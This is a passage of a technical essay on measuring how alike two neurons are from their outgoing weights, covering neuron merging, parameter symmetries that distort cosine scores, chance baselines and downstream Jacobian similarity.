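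This difference affects the automatic labelling of features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature failed to capture its effect on the model's output. Descriptions based on the tokens that the feature promotes captured this effect better, and combining the two kinds of description gave the best results in tests of both inputs and outputs. A label based only on what activates a neuron, or only on its outgoing weights, is therefore incomplete.

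### Left- and right-facing dog heads

Some neurons fall between identical and opposite detectors because they detect different versions of the same thing. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate neurons for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Over three layers, the network keeps mirrored pathways for the two directions, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were somewhat surprised that training had produced it, since the network could have detected heads in both directions by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

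The left- and right-facing detectors respond to different inputs, and neither can replace the other without losing information about direction. But their features are related, and activation similarity is bad at finding this relationship. If each detector is on for a fraction p of inputs and they are never on together, their correlation is −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.01 when p is 1%. Two independent detectors would have a correlation of 0, which is almost the same. Outgoing similarity could do better, because the two detectors feed the same later neuron.

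Detectors for left-facing and right-facing features can have opposite or matching outgoing weights, depending on the layer. In an idealised version of the circuit, a left-facing detector has a weight of 1 to the next left-facing unit and −1 to the next right-facing unit, while a right-facing detector has the reverse. Their outgoing vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have a cosine of −1. At the next stage, where the pathways meet, the detectors for the same two features both excite the same unit. If that were their only target, the cosine would be 1.

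The position of the weights also matters. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image, so each connection between two neurons consists of several weights. Olah and colleagues report that the weights from the left- and right-facing detectors extend in different directions from the centre of the grid, which lets the snouts meet at the same point. If the weights at three neighbouring positions were (1, 1, 0) for one detector and (0, 1, 1) for the other, their cosine would be 0.5, but summing each detector's weights over positions first would give a cosine of 1. Comparing neurons in convolutional layers therefore requires deciding whether the position of an effect is part of a neuron's function.

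A shared target is also weaker evidence of functional similarity than the dog-head example suggests. Olah and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several different cases, and count both the dog-head neurons and polysemantic neurons as examples. A cat-face detector and a car detector could both feed the neuron that responds to cats and cars, just as the two dog-head detectors feed the neuron that unites them. The connecting weights could be the same in both circuits, so you would have to know what the neurons detect to tell which circuit combines related features.

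### When one neuron can replace another

Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias can always be merged by adding their outgoing vectors. To prove this, let neurons i and j have the same activation function, incoming weights and bias. Their pre-activations are then equal for every input, so h_i = h_j, and their joint contribution to the next layer is

h_i w_i + h_j w_j = h_i (w_i + w_j)

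Deleting neuron j and replacing w_i with w_i + w_j therefore leaves the pre-activations z unchanged, along with everything the network computes from them. This holds whenever the two neurons have equal activities, even if their incoming weights differ. *DeepAbstract* (2020), which merges neurons to make networks easier to verify, proves this more general rule.

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, used the rule to shrink trained networks and called the addition of outgoing weights "surgery". They connected it to the saying that neurons which fire together wire together. But their method starts by finding neurons with similar incoming weights, which fire together, and then adds their outgoing weights. This gives no reason to think that neurons with similar outgoing weights fire together.

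Trained neurons rarely have identical incoming weights, so Srinivas and Babu also derived a limit on the error from merging neurons that are only similar. Let v_i and v_j be the incoming weight vectors, each with the bias as an extra entry, and let x be the layer's input with an extra entry of 1. Merging changes z by (h_i − h_j)w_j. The slope of a ReLU or sigmoid is never more than 1, so the activities cannot differ by more than the pre-activations do. It follows that

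‖change in z‖² ≤ ‖w_j‖² ‖v_i − v_j‖² ‖x‖²

The limit on how much merging two neurons can change z depends on the length of the deleted neuron's outgoing vector, w_j, but not on its direction. If ‖w_j‖ is 2, the incoming vectors differ by 0.1 and the input has length 3, then merging changes z by at most 0.6, whether the outgoing vectors are parallel, orthogonal or opposite.

Srinivas and Babu repeatedly merged the pair with the smallest product of these two weight terms, averaged over the next layer's units. When they removed 420 of the 500 neurons in a layer of a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 99.06% to 98.35%. Removing the same number according to the size of their weights reduced accuracy to 96.50%. In a smaller network that detected spam, their method failed when they deleted neurons without adding the deleted neurons' outgoing weights to those of the remaining neurons.

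*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule to simplify networks that are part of larger optimisation problems. It merges two neurons if their activities have a correlation of at least 0.99 on a sample of inputs and they are active on nearly the same inputs, regardless of their outgoing vectors. The method finds the multiple α of neuron i's activity that best matches neuron j's, adds αw_j to w_i, and corrects the next layer's biases for the remaining average error. Together with a step that removes or fixes neurons that are almost always off or on, this cut the time needed to solve an aviation fuel production problem by 40 to 50%.

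Equal outgoing vectors do not allow the same kind of merger. If w_i = w_j = w, the pair contributes (h_i + h_j)w, so a single neuron with the same outgoing direction could replace them only if its activity were h_i + h_j, up to scale and a constant that the next layer's biases can absorb. For ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the sum is |x|, which rises on both sides of zero. A single ReLU neuron is flat on one side, even after scaling or adding a constant. More generally, the sum of two ReLU neurons usually bends in two places, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do.

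For networks with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped function similar to the sigmoid but with values from −1 to 1, there is a complete answer. Farrugia-Roberts builds on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann, which shows that a smaller network can compute the same function only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- A neuron has no outgoing weight.
- A neuron has no incoming weight, so its activity is constant.
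- Two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias.
- Two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Farrugia-Roberts extends his results to several inputs and outputs, where "no weight" means that the whole vector is zero. If none of the four conditions holds, every neuron is necessary, even if all of them have the same outgoing vector.

ReLU neurons allow an exception because they can behave linearly on the relevant inputs. Serra, Kumar and colleagues call a ReLU neuron stably active if its pre-activation is never negative for a valid input, which means its activity equals its pre-activation. If two stably active neurons have the same outgoing vector, a single neuron with the sum of their incoming weights and the sum of their biases can replace both. In the four-neuron network from earlier, neurons 1 and 2 compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and w₂ is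 twice w₁. If x₁ and x₂ are pixel values between 0 and 1, a single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), with the outgoing vector w₁, can replace both. But the two pixels may still be unrelated, so being able to merge two neurons does not show that their features are related.

Linearity also explains the second row of the table, because the pair contributes xw, which is linear in x. If x never falls below −B, a single neuron computing ReLU(x + B) with outgoing vector w can replace the pair, once −Bw is added to the next layer's biases. These two neurons can therefore be merged when their outgoing vectors are opposite, but not when they are equal.

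Training affects how often the exception applies. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) looked for neurons they could remove from digit classifiers without changing the output for any valid image. They removed neurons with constant outputs and merged neurons that were active for every valid image and had linearly dependent incoming weights. In networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, they could remove none after ordinary training. When training strongly penalised large weights, they could remove an average of 37 neurons from one layer and 25 from the other.

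### From shared outgoing weights to related features

None of the results on merging rules out a looser inference, that neurons with similar outgoing weights probably detect related features. The argument needs several steps:

1. Neurons i and j have nearly proportional outgoing weight vectors.
2. A change in either neuron therefore has nearly the same effect on the next layer, up to scale.
3. Training tends to send related features to the same targets and unrelated features to different ones. (This premise needs support.)
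4. Each neuron mainly represents one feature.
5. Neurons i and j therefore probably represent related features.

We can tell from the weights alone whether two outgoing vectors are nearly proportional and how that affects the next layer. We can be less sure that each neuron represents one feature. If neuron i responds to both cats and cars, its outgoing vector may match a dog detector's because of its role in detecting cats. We would then learn nothing from the match about what the neuron does when it responds to a car.

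The argument depends mostly on the claim about training, and whether that claim is true depends on what "related" means. A spam filter might have one neuron that detects unfamiliar senders and another that detects exclamation marks. Both features are evidence of spam, so both neurons should raise the same output. If we call the features related for that reason, "related" means little more than "sent to the same targets", and the conclusion adds almost nothing to the measurement. To be informative, the argument needs a separate test of whether two features are related, such as whether people give similar descriptions of the inputs that activate them.

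The claim fails a test of that kind in some networks. If the spam filter has only one output unit, every neuron in its last hidden layer has an outgoing vector with a single entry. Any two neurons with nonzero weights then have an outgoing similarity of 1 or −1, whatever they detect. A next layer with many units allows training to give unrelated features different targets, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

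Evidence that neurons with similar outgoing weights are related also has to include how often unrelated neurons share targets. Suppose 1% of the pairs in a layer are related, and 80% of those have an outgoing similarity above some threshold. If 5% of unrelated pairs also exceed the threshold, only about 14% of the pairs above it are related. If only 0.1% of unrelated pairs exceed it, the figure is 89%. Showing that related features usually share targets, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

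## How rescaling and chance affect the score

Unrelated neurons can get a high similarity score by chance. They can also get one because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs, and the same two neurons can have a cosine near 0 in one set and near 1 in another. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues start from the principle that a measure of similarity should not change when a model's predicted probabilities stay the same.

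The cosine of outgoing weights meets this standard for only some changes. The table lists five changes that do not affect the outputs. It is based on the catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). "Incoming weights" here include the bias.

| Change | Where the outputs stay the same | Effect on the cosine | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by λ > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by λ | ReLU neurons | None | None needed |
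| Do the same to a target unit | ReLU targets | Can be large | Normalise the rows of W |
| Reverse the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights | tanh neurons | Reverses the sign | Absolute cosine |
| Do the same to a target unit | tanh targets | None | None needed |
| Add a constant to all of a neuron's outgoing weights | Logits that feed a softmax | Can be large | Centre each column of W |

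### Scaling a neuron and scaling its targets

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive λ multiplies its activity by λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ restores its original contribution to the next layer. If two neurons have the outgoing vectors (2, 1) and (4, 3), their dot product is 11 and their cosine is 0.98. Rescaling the first neuron with λ = 10 changes its outgoing vector to (0.2, 0.1) and reduces the dot product to 1.1, but the cosine is still 0.98. This is a strong reason to prefer the cosine to the dot product in a ReLU network.

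If the next layer's units are also ReLU neurons, rescaling one of them changes the cosine. For example, two hidden neurons with outgoing vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the incoming weights of the first neuron in the next layer by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights by 1/10 and its outgoing weights by 10 instead gives a cosine of about −0.98.

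*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states the general rule. If each hidden neuron has a positive factor λ, multiplying the weight from neuron i to unit k by λ_k/λ_i and the bias of unit k by λ_k leaves the function unchanged. The cosine removes the factor 1/λ_i, which all entries of a column share, but not λ_k, which can differ between entries. Scaling a target by 10 makes it count 100 times as much in the dot product. This has the same effect as setting m_k = 100 in the weighted cosine described earlier, but here the weighting is not a deliberate choice.

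Recommender systems have the same problem. They often represent users and items by vectors whose dot product predicts a rating. Multiplying one entry of every item vector by a nonzero number and dividing the same entry of every user vector by that number leaves the predictions unchanged. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosines between such vectors can be arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem comes from training that leaves the angles free, and that it disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. That remedy would not work for outgoing weights in a ReLU network, because after a target is rescaled, the factors λ_i can bring every outgoing vector back to length 1 without reversing the change in the cosines.

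It helps to divide each row of W by its norm, so that each target's incoming weights have a length of 1. In the example, the first target's row is (1, 1) before the rescaling and (10, 10) after it, and both become (0.71, 0.71). The second row is (1, −1) in both cases and becomes (0.71, −0.71). The two neurons then have the outgoing vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), whose cosine is 0 for both versions of the network.

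In a larger layer, this repair has a drawback, because the norm of a row depends on the scale of every neuron. Suppose a third neuron has the outgoing vector (0, 1). Normalising the rows then gives the first two neurons a cosine of 0.2. If we rescale the third neuron's vector to (0, 10) before normalising, the cosine rises to 0.96, even though the first two neurons' outgoing weights have not changed.

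Normalising the neurons first avoids this problem. This means dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their norm, multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, and only then normalising the rows that lead to the next layer. Done layer by layer from the inputs, whose scale the data fix, this gives the same table of cosines for every rescaled version of the network. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) gets a standard set of weights with a different procedure, which balances the size of the weights across the network without changing its function.

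Training can also determine the scales. A penalty on squared weights is lowest when each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so a network trained with such a penalty has less freedom to rescale them. But the cosines then partly reflect the penalty, a side effect that Steck and colleagues warn about in deep models generally. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's pre-activation over a batch of inputs, gives more freedom, because it makes the scale of a target's row irrelevant even without a matching change to the target's outgoing weights. Normalising the rows clearly makes sense in that case. It is a bad idea for logits, because their scale affects the probabilities.

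A single oversized target might strongly affect the cosine even in a layer with hundreds of targets, since a few dimensions can have this effect in the activities of language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in later layers, between one and five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the cosine between tokens. In one layer of BERT, removing a single dimension changed the cosines so much that the old values explained less than 5% of the variance in the new ones. Those vectors contain activities rather than weights, so the result does not show that outgoing weights have the same problem, but this is easy to check. The cosine is a sum of products, one for each target, so listing the largest products shows whether a high score depends on a single target. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses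 a similar breakdown for word vectors and derives the chance distribution of each product to identify the significant ones.

Changing the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream can also affect the score, because invertible linear transformations can alter the cosines between vectors, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out. Rotations preserve these cosines, and the stream's normalisation rules out most other transformations.

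### Reversing signs

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that the scaling argument does not apply to sigmoid or tanh neurons. But because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. This reversal turns a cosine of 0.9 with another neuron into −0.9. Reversing a target unit does not change the cosine, because it flips the sign of the same entry in both outgoing vectors, so the product of those entries stays the same.

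Sigmoid neurons allow almost the same change. Since σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), reversing a neuron's incoming weights changes its activity from h_i to 1 − h_i. Changing its outgoing vector to −w_i and adding w_i to the next layer's biases restores that layer's original pre-activations. So only the absolute value of the cosine is meaningful in sigmoid and tanh networks. In ReLU networks the sign is informative, because a neuron that is active when x is high is not interchangeable with one that is active when x is low.

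### Duplicate and idle neurons

Duplicate neurons can divide their joint effect among their outgoing weights in any way, and no rescaling corrects for this. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows what stays fixed in networks with one hidden layer: for ReLU neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary, the sum of their outgoing vectors, each multiplied by the norm of that neuron's incoming weights. Adding two neurons with the same incoming weights and outgoing vectors u and −u also leaves the network's output unchanged, because they cancel for every input. Since u can be any vector, it could match the outgoing weights of any neuron already in the layer.

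The same paper shows that preferring small weights can remove much of this freedom. Among networks that are equivalent in this sense, and under certain conditions, the lowest possible sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the norms of these fixed vectors. A network reaches that minimum only if duplicates have outgoing vectors in the same direction. In the previous section's example, the two neurons that compute ReLU(x) could have the outgoing vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5); (1, 0) and (0, 1); or (2, 2) and (−1, −1). After the best rescaling of each version, the sums of squared weights are 2.8, 4 and 8.5. The version with the smallest sum has a cosine of 1, so a low cosine between two true duplicates would be surprising in a network trained with a strong penalty on weights.

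Theiss and colleagues studied a different comparison, the similarity between the hidden activities that different inputs produce. They found that networks with the same function can have similarity patterns that correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any reference pattern, if the networks have enough extra neurons and there are few enough test inputs. So measuring activities does not avoid the problem of arbitrary weights.

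*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes changes to a ReLU network, called hidden symmetries, that preserve its function but go beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. For example, if a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any values. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report that reordering and reversing neurons account for all function-preserving changes under known conditions. Before scoring a ReLU layer, it is therefore sensible to merge duplicates and remove neurons that never fire. Identifying neurons that never fire requires data, or at least known limits on the inputs.

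### Adding a constant to the logits

If the targets are logits that feed a softmax, adding the same number to all of a neuron's outgoing weights raises every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can still change the cosine between two neurons' outgoing vectors. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. Adding 10 to every weight gives (11, 9, 10) and (10, 11, 9), with a cosine of 299/302 = 0.99. Adding 10 to the first vector's weights and subtracting 10 from the second's gives a cosine of −0.997. Centring each vector, by subtracting its mean from each weight, restores the original pair and the cosine of −0.5 in both cases.

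*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), a paper at an interpretability workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, studies a related problem. A label representation is the vector whose dot product with the last hidden layer's activities gives the logit of one label, such as an image class or a next token. These vectors are the rows of the output matrix, while the outgoing weight vectors compared here are its columns, one for each neuron.

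They prove that, for any two label representations in a softmax classifier, another classifier gives the same probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 or −1 between those two representations. To construct it, they add the same vector t to every label representation. This changes every logit by the same amount, t · h, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, the representations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−1.5, −1.5) gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Adding (−3, 0) instead gives (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), which have a cosine of 1.

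Centring the rows removes this ambiguity, but the centred cosine may still be a poor guide to the probabilities. Nielsen (2026) cautions about this in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, an earlier version of the work. Suppose four labels have the representations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are already centred and equally long. For the activities (10, 10), the first two labels each get a probability of almost exactly 0.5, although their cosine is 0.

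The result also depends on the classifier. Nielsen and Grivas show that if each label has its own sigmoid, so that several labels can apply at once, the cosines between label representations determine which combinations of labels the model can predict. For a softmax classifier, the possible rankings of the labels depend instead on the cosines between all the difference vectors, each of which is one label representation minus another.

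The same freedom affects comparisons between columns, because adding t to every row adds the number t_i to every entry of column i. This can bring the cosine of two columns as close to 1 or −1 as we like, as in the example with 10, but it usually cannot reach those values because the differences between a column's entries stay the same. The same repair also works for columns, since subtracting the average row from every row subtracts each column's mean from its entries. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) assumes this form without loss of generality.

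In a ReLU network, comparing columns has an advantage over comparing rows because rescaling a hidden neuron does not change the cosine between columns. Rescaling multiplies the neuron's whole column by one number but only one entry in each row, so it can change the cosine between rows even after centring. The findings on label combinations and rankings concern rows only.

### Scores of random vectors

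If two neurons have a cosine of 0.3 after all these corrections, whether that is high depends on the number of targets, m. When two vectors point in random directions in m dimensions, with every direction equally likely, their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. We can derive the standard deviation by normalising both vectors and rotating the coordinate system so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector, whose m squared entries add up to 1. These squared entries all have the same average, so each averages 1/m, which is the variance of the cosine because its mean is 0.

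*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also gives the full distribution, which it uses as a baseline for text embeddings. The density of the cosine z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((m−3)/2). The table shows the consequences for different numbers of targets.

| Targets | Standard deviation | Chance of a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 | Chance of a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8 |
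|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 67% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 768 | 0.036 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

With three targets, every score from −1 to 1 is equally likely by chance. With two, scores near −1 and 1 are the most likely. Centring removes one dimension, so three centred logits behave like two targets. A score of 0.3 is unremarkable with ten targets, but with 768 it is more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

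These figures help with the problem from the previous section, where the value of a high score depended on whether 5% or 0.1% of unrelated pairs exceeded the threshold. If unrelated neurons had random outgoing directions, the threshold would have to be 0.82 with ten targets, but only 0.11 with 768, to keep the share of unrelated pairs above it to 0.1%. A network that classifies digits has only ten outputs, so its last hidden layer is a poor place to look for meaningful pairs.

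Having few targets also limits how far training can separate the neurons. With m targets, at most m neurons can have outgoing weight vectors that are all at right angles to one another. For n neurons, the table of cosines has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least n²/m. The average squared cosine between different neurons is therefore at least (n − m) / (m(n − 1)). For 3,072 neurons and ten targets, this minimum is about 0.1, so a typical cosine is at least about 0.32 in size however well training separates the neurons. Random vectors have almost exactly the same typical cosine.

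### The largest of millions of scores

People who search a layer for similar neurons look at the highest scores, which are high partly because there are so many pairs. An MLP layer in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, which form 4.7 million pairs, and each neuron writes to 768 coordinates. A common rule is to treat anything beyond three standard deviations as significant, which here means a cosine above 0.11 or below −0.11. If the vectors were random, about 0.3% of pairs, or almost 13,000 in this layer, would be beyond that limit.

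*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives how extreme the angles become when there are many random vectors. As the number of neurons n and the number of targets m both grow, the largest cosine approaches

√(1 − e^(−4β)), where β = ln(n)/m

For 3,072 neurons and 768 targets, β is 0.0105 and the formula gives 0.20. The typical maximum at this size is slightly lower, about 0.18. A cosine of 0.5 would therefore be well above the level expected by chance, even for the best of 4.7 million pairs. With ten targets, the best pair among 3,072 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.97.

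### Transforms that raise the chance level

Under the transforms that leave no negative weights, unrelated neurons score well above 0 on average. If each transformed weight is an independent draw with mean μ and variance σ², the cosine of two unrelated neurons with many targets is close to μ²/(μ² + σ²). For weights from a normal distribution with mean 0, this gives:

- 0.64 for absolute values
- 0.33 for squares
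- 0.32 for positive parts

With fewer targets, the average score for absolute values is even higher. It is 0.72 for four targets with normally distributed weights. Neurons A and D from the earlier example scored 0.80 with absolute values, so they are hardly more similar than two random neurons. Centring the transformed weights brings the average back to 0, which makes the Pearson correlation of absolute weights easier to interpret than their cosine. A threshold chosen for one transform is unsuitable for another. At a threshold of 0.5, nearly every pair in a wide random layer would pass with absolute values, but almost none would pass with signed weights.

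### A shared mean direction

Real outgoing vectors may also share a direction. Suppose each one is the sum of a common vector and an independent random part, and the common vector accounts for 30% of the average squared length. In a layer with many targets, any two unrelated neurons then have a cosine of about 0.3. Since this applies to every pair, a cosine of 0.3 doesn't show that two particular neurons are unusually similar, even though random directions would almost never produce one that high with 768 targets.

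Such shared directions are common in text models. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), most cosines between the input embeddings of different tokens are positive for almost every model, sometimes by a wide margin. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), the vectors from trained text encoders also lie in a narrow cone, so unrelated texts still have a large positive cosine whose level depends on the encoder. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen similarity metrics and concluded that this unevenness determines when another metric works better than the cosine. None of these vectors are the outgoing weights of neurons, so the strength of the shared direction has to be measured in the layer itself, and the average of all its pairwise cosines is a good start.

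Subtracting the layer's average outgoing vector removes the shared direction. In a small layer, it also creates negative scores, because vectors that add up to zero cannot all point the same way. Four such vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −0.33. With 3,072 neurons, the effect is negligible. Reporting each pair's rank among all pairs in the layer, instead of its cosine, leaves the weights unchanged but still requires choosing a cutoff.

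Unequal target scales spread out the scores without changing their mean. If one of 768 targets has weights ten times as large as the others, the standard deviation of the scores for random vectors rises from 0.036 to about 0.10. The scores then vary as much as they would with fewer than 100 equally scaled targets.

### Shuffled and untrained networks as baselines

Real weights are rarely normally distributed and equally scaled, so it is safer to build the chance distribution from the network itself. One method is to shuffle the weights and recalculate all the scores. The weights can be shuffled in several ways, each suited to a different question.

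Shuffling all the entries of W keeps only the overall distribution of weights. Shuffling within each row reassigns each target's weights among the neurons, so it also keeps that target's scale and average weight. Suppose every neuron in a large layer has a weight of 10 to the first of ten targets and weights of 1 or −1 at random to the other nine. The average cosine between neurons is 100/109, or 0.92. Shuffling the whole matrix spreads the weights of 10 among all the targets and reduces the average to about 0.06, so nearly every real pair looks significant. Shuffling within rows leaves the average at 0.92, which correctly suggests that no pair is unusually similar for this layer. The row shuffle is therefore the better baseline for finding neurons that are more alike than the rest of their layer.

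*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compares each trained network with 50 copies in which every layer's weight matrix has been shuffled. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) also tries shuffling only the nonzero weights. This matters after pruning, which sets many weights to zero, because a full shuffle changes which neurons have any connections.

Lange and colleagues include an untrained network of the same shape as a baseline, which shows what the architecture produces before any learning. For outgoing similarity, this baseline usually adds little to the formulas above, because most networks start with independent random weights. It is more useful for measures that also depend on the inputs or on several layers. If the trained network started from that same untrained network, comparing the two tables shows which pairs were already similar by chance.

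Any baseline should be calculated for the same number that is reported. The highest score in a layer should therefore be compared with the highest score in each shuffled copy, since comparing it with typical shuffled pairs would ignore the search through millions of pairs. If the real maximum is higher than the maximum in all of 50 copies, the probability of this by chance is 1/51, or about 2%. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, make the same recommendation for comparisons between whole models. Earlier work had suggested that different models' representations become more alike as the models grow. When the researchers corrected for chance, that trend largely disappeared for a popular measure of overall similarity, but the agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

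## Effects beyond the next layer

Even when two neurons' outgoing vectors are much more alike than chance would explain, this only shows that the neurons affect the next layer in similar ways. The effect on the output is usually what matters, and the layers in between can increase or reduce the similarity. In a plain feedforward network, two neurons whose outgoing vectors have a cosine of exactly 1 also affect the output in the same way, apart from scale. At any lower cosine, the similarity of their effects on the output depends on the later weights.

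### Two counterexamples

Suppose one neuron has the outgoing vector (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both target units are active. Their outgoing similarity is 0, but if the output is the sum of the two units, raising either neuron's activation by 1 raises the output by 1, so both neurons have the same effect on it. The two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1, which merge in a later layer, have a similar structure.

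Two neurons with similar outgoing vectors can also have opposite effects on the output. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. Suppose the output is 0.01 times the first unit in the next layer plus 10 times the second. Raising the first neuron by 1 then changes the output by 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, and raising the second changes it by 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The two vectors differ only in their small second entries, but the output depends on the second unit a thousand times as strongly as on the first.

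How much the later layers can change a cosine depends on how unevenly they treat different directions. Let κ be the ratio between the largest and the smallest effect that a change in z of a fixed size can have on the output. If θ is the angle between two outgoing vectors and θ′ is the angle between their effects on the output, then for small changes

tan(θ/2) / κ ≤ tan(θ′/2) ≤ κ tan(θ/2)

With κ = 2, a cosine of 0.98 cannot fall below 0.92, but a cosine of 0.5 can end up anywhere between −0.14 and 0.85. With κ = 10, even a cosine of 0.98 can drop to 0. In both counterexamples, some changes in z leave the output unchanged, so κ is infinite and there is no limit on how much the cosine can change.

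### The Jacobian form

To calculate the effect on the output, suppose that the network has one more layer after z:

y = A ReLU(z) + c

Here y contains the outputs, c their biases, and A the weights from the next layer's units to the outputs. For a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. These entries are the gates. (A and D are matrices here, not the example neurons from earlier.) A small change δ in the hidden activities h changes z by Wδ, the next layer's activities by DWδ, and the outputs by ADWδ. The Jacobian of the outputs with respect to h is therefore

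J = ADW

Column i of J is the effect of neuron i on every output. The dot products of all pairs of columns are

JᵀJ = WᵀDAᵀADW

The weights are the same for every input, so only the gates need averaging:

E[JᵀJ] = WᵀQW, where Q = E[DAᵀAD]

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) derives the same form for networks of any depth, with the Jacobian of all later layers in place of A. This Jacobian also varies with the input. Dividing each entry of WᵀQW by the square roots of the two matching diagonal entries gives a downstream cosine for each pair of neurons.

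When A is fixed, entry Q_kl is the dot product of the outgoing vectors of units k and l, multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which both units are active. The diagonal entries determine how much each target counts, as the weights m_k did in the weighted cosine. The off-diagonal entries let two different targets count as partly the same, as the first counterexample requires. In that example, every entry of Q is 1, and the downstream cosine is 1.

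The gates make this score depend on the data. For example, the outgoing vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. Suppose each target unit connects to its own output unit with a weight of 1. If the first target is always active and the second is active on a fraction p of inputs, the downstream cosine is (1 − 9p) / (1 + 9p). This is −0.8 when the second target is always active, 0 when it is active on one input in nine, and 1 when it is never active. The Jacobian describes only small changes. Switching a neuron off completely may open or close gates, and then its effect can differ from the one J gives.

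Rescaling a ReLU target can change the outgoing similarity a lot, but it does not affect the downstream cosine. The same factor multiplies the target's row of W and divides its column of A, so it cancels and ADW stays the same.

### When the plain Gram matrix is enough

If the later layers treat all directions in z alike, Q is a multiple of the identity matrix. WᵀQW is then a multiple of WᵀW, so the downstream cosine equals the outgoing similarity for every pair of neurons.

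Later layers with random weights do this on average. Suppose there is one output, whose weights from the next layer are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two different weights averages 0, so the off-diagonal entries of Q also average 0. If each unit is active on half of the inputs, the diagonal entries average 1/2, so the average Q is half the identity matrix. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* for ReLU networks of any depth, with normally distributed inputs and random later layers whose width goes to infinity. This result does not help much with a trained network, because training makes the later layers more sensitive to some directions than others.

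At the last hidden layer, the match is exact even after training, because the Jacobian of the logits is W itself and Q is the identity matrix. Nyström confirms that this holds for several outputs as well as for one. It depends on using the logits. If the outputs are the probabilities after softmax, collected in a vector p, the Jacobian is

J = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. Each row of the matrix in brackets adds up to 0, so a constant added to all of a neuron's outgoing weights drops out without any centring. Classes with negligible probabilities hardly count, however similar or different the weights to them are.

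### Ways to look further ahead

There are several ways to take later layers into account, and they need different amounts of data.

| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product of weight matrices | None | Treats every unit as active |
| Product of absolute weights | None | Ignores signs and cancellation |
| Averaged Jacobian | Inputs | Covers only small changes |
| Second derivatives of the loss | Inputs and, in general, correct answers | Can give confident predictions little influence |

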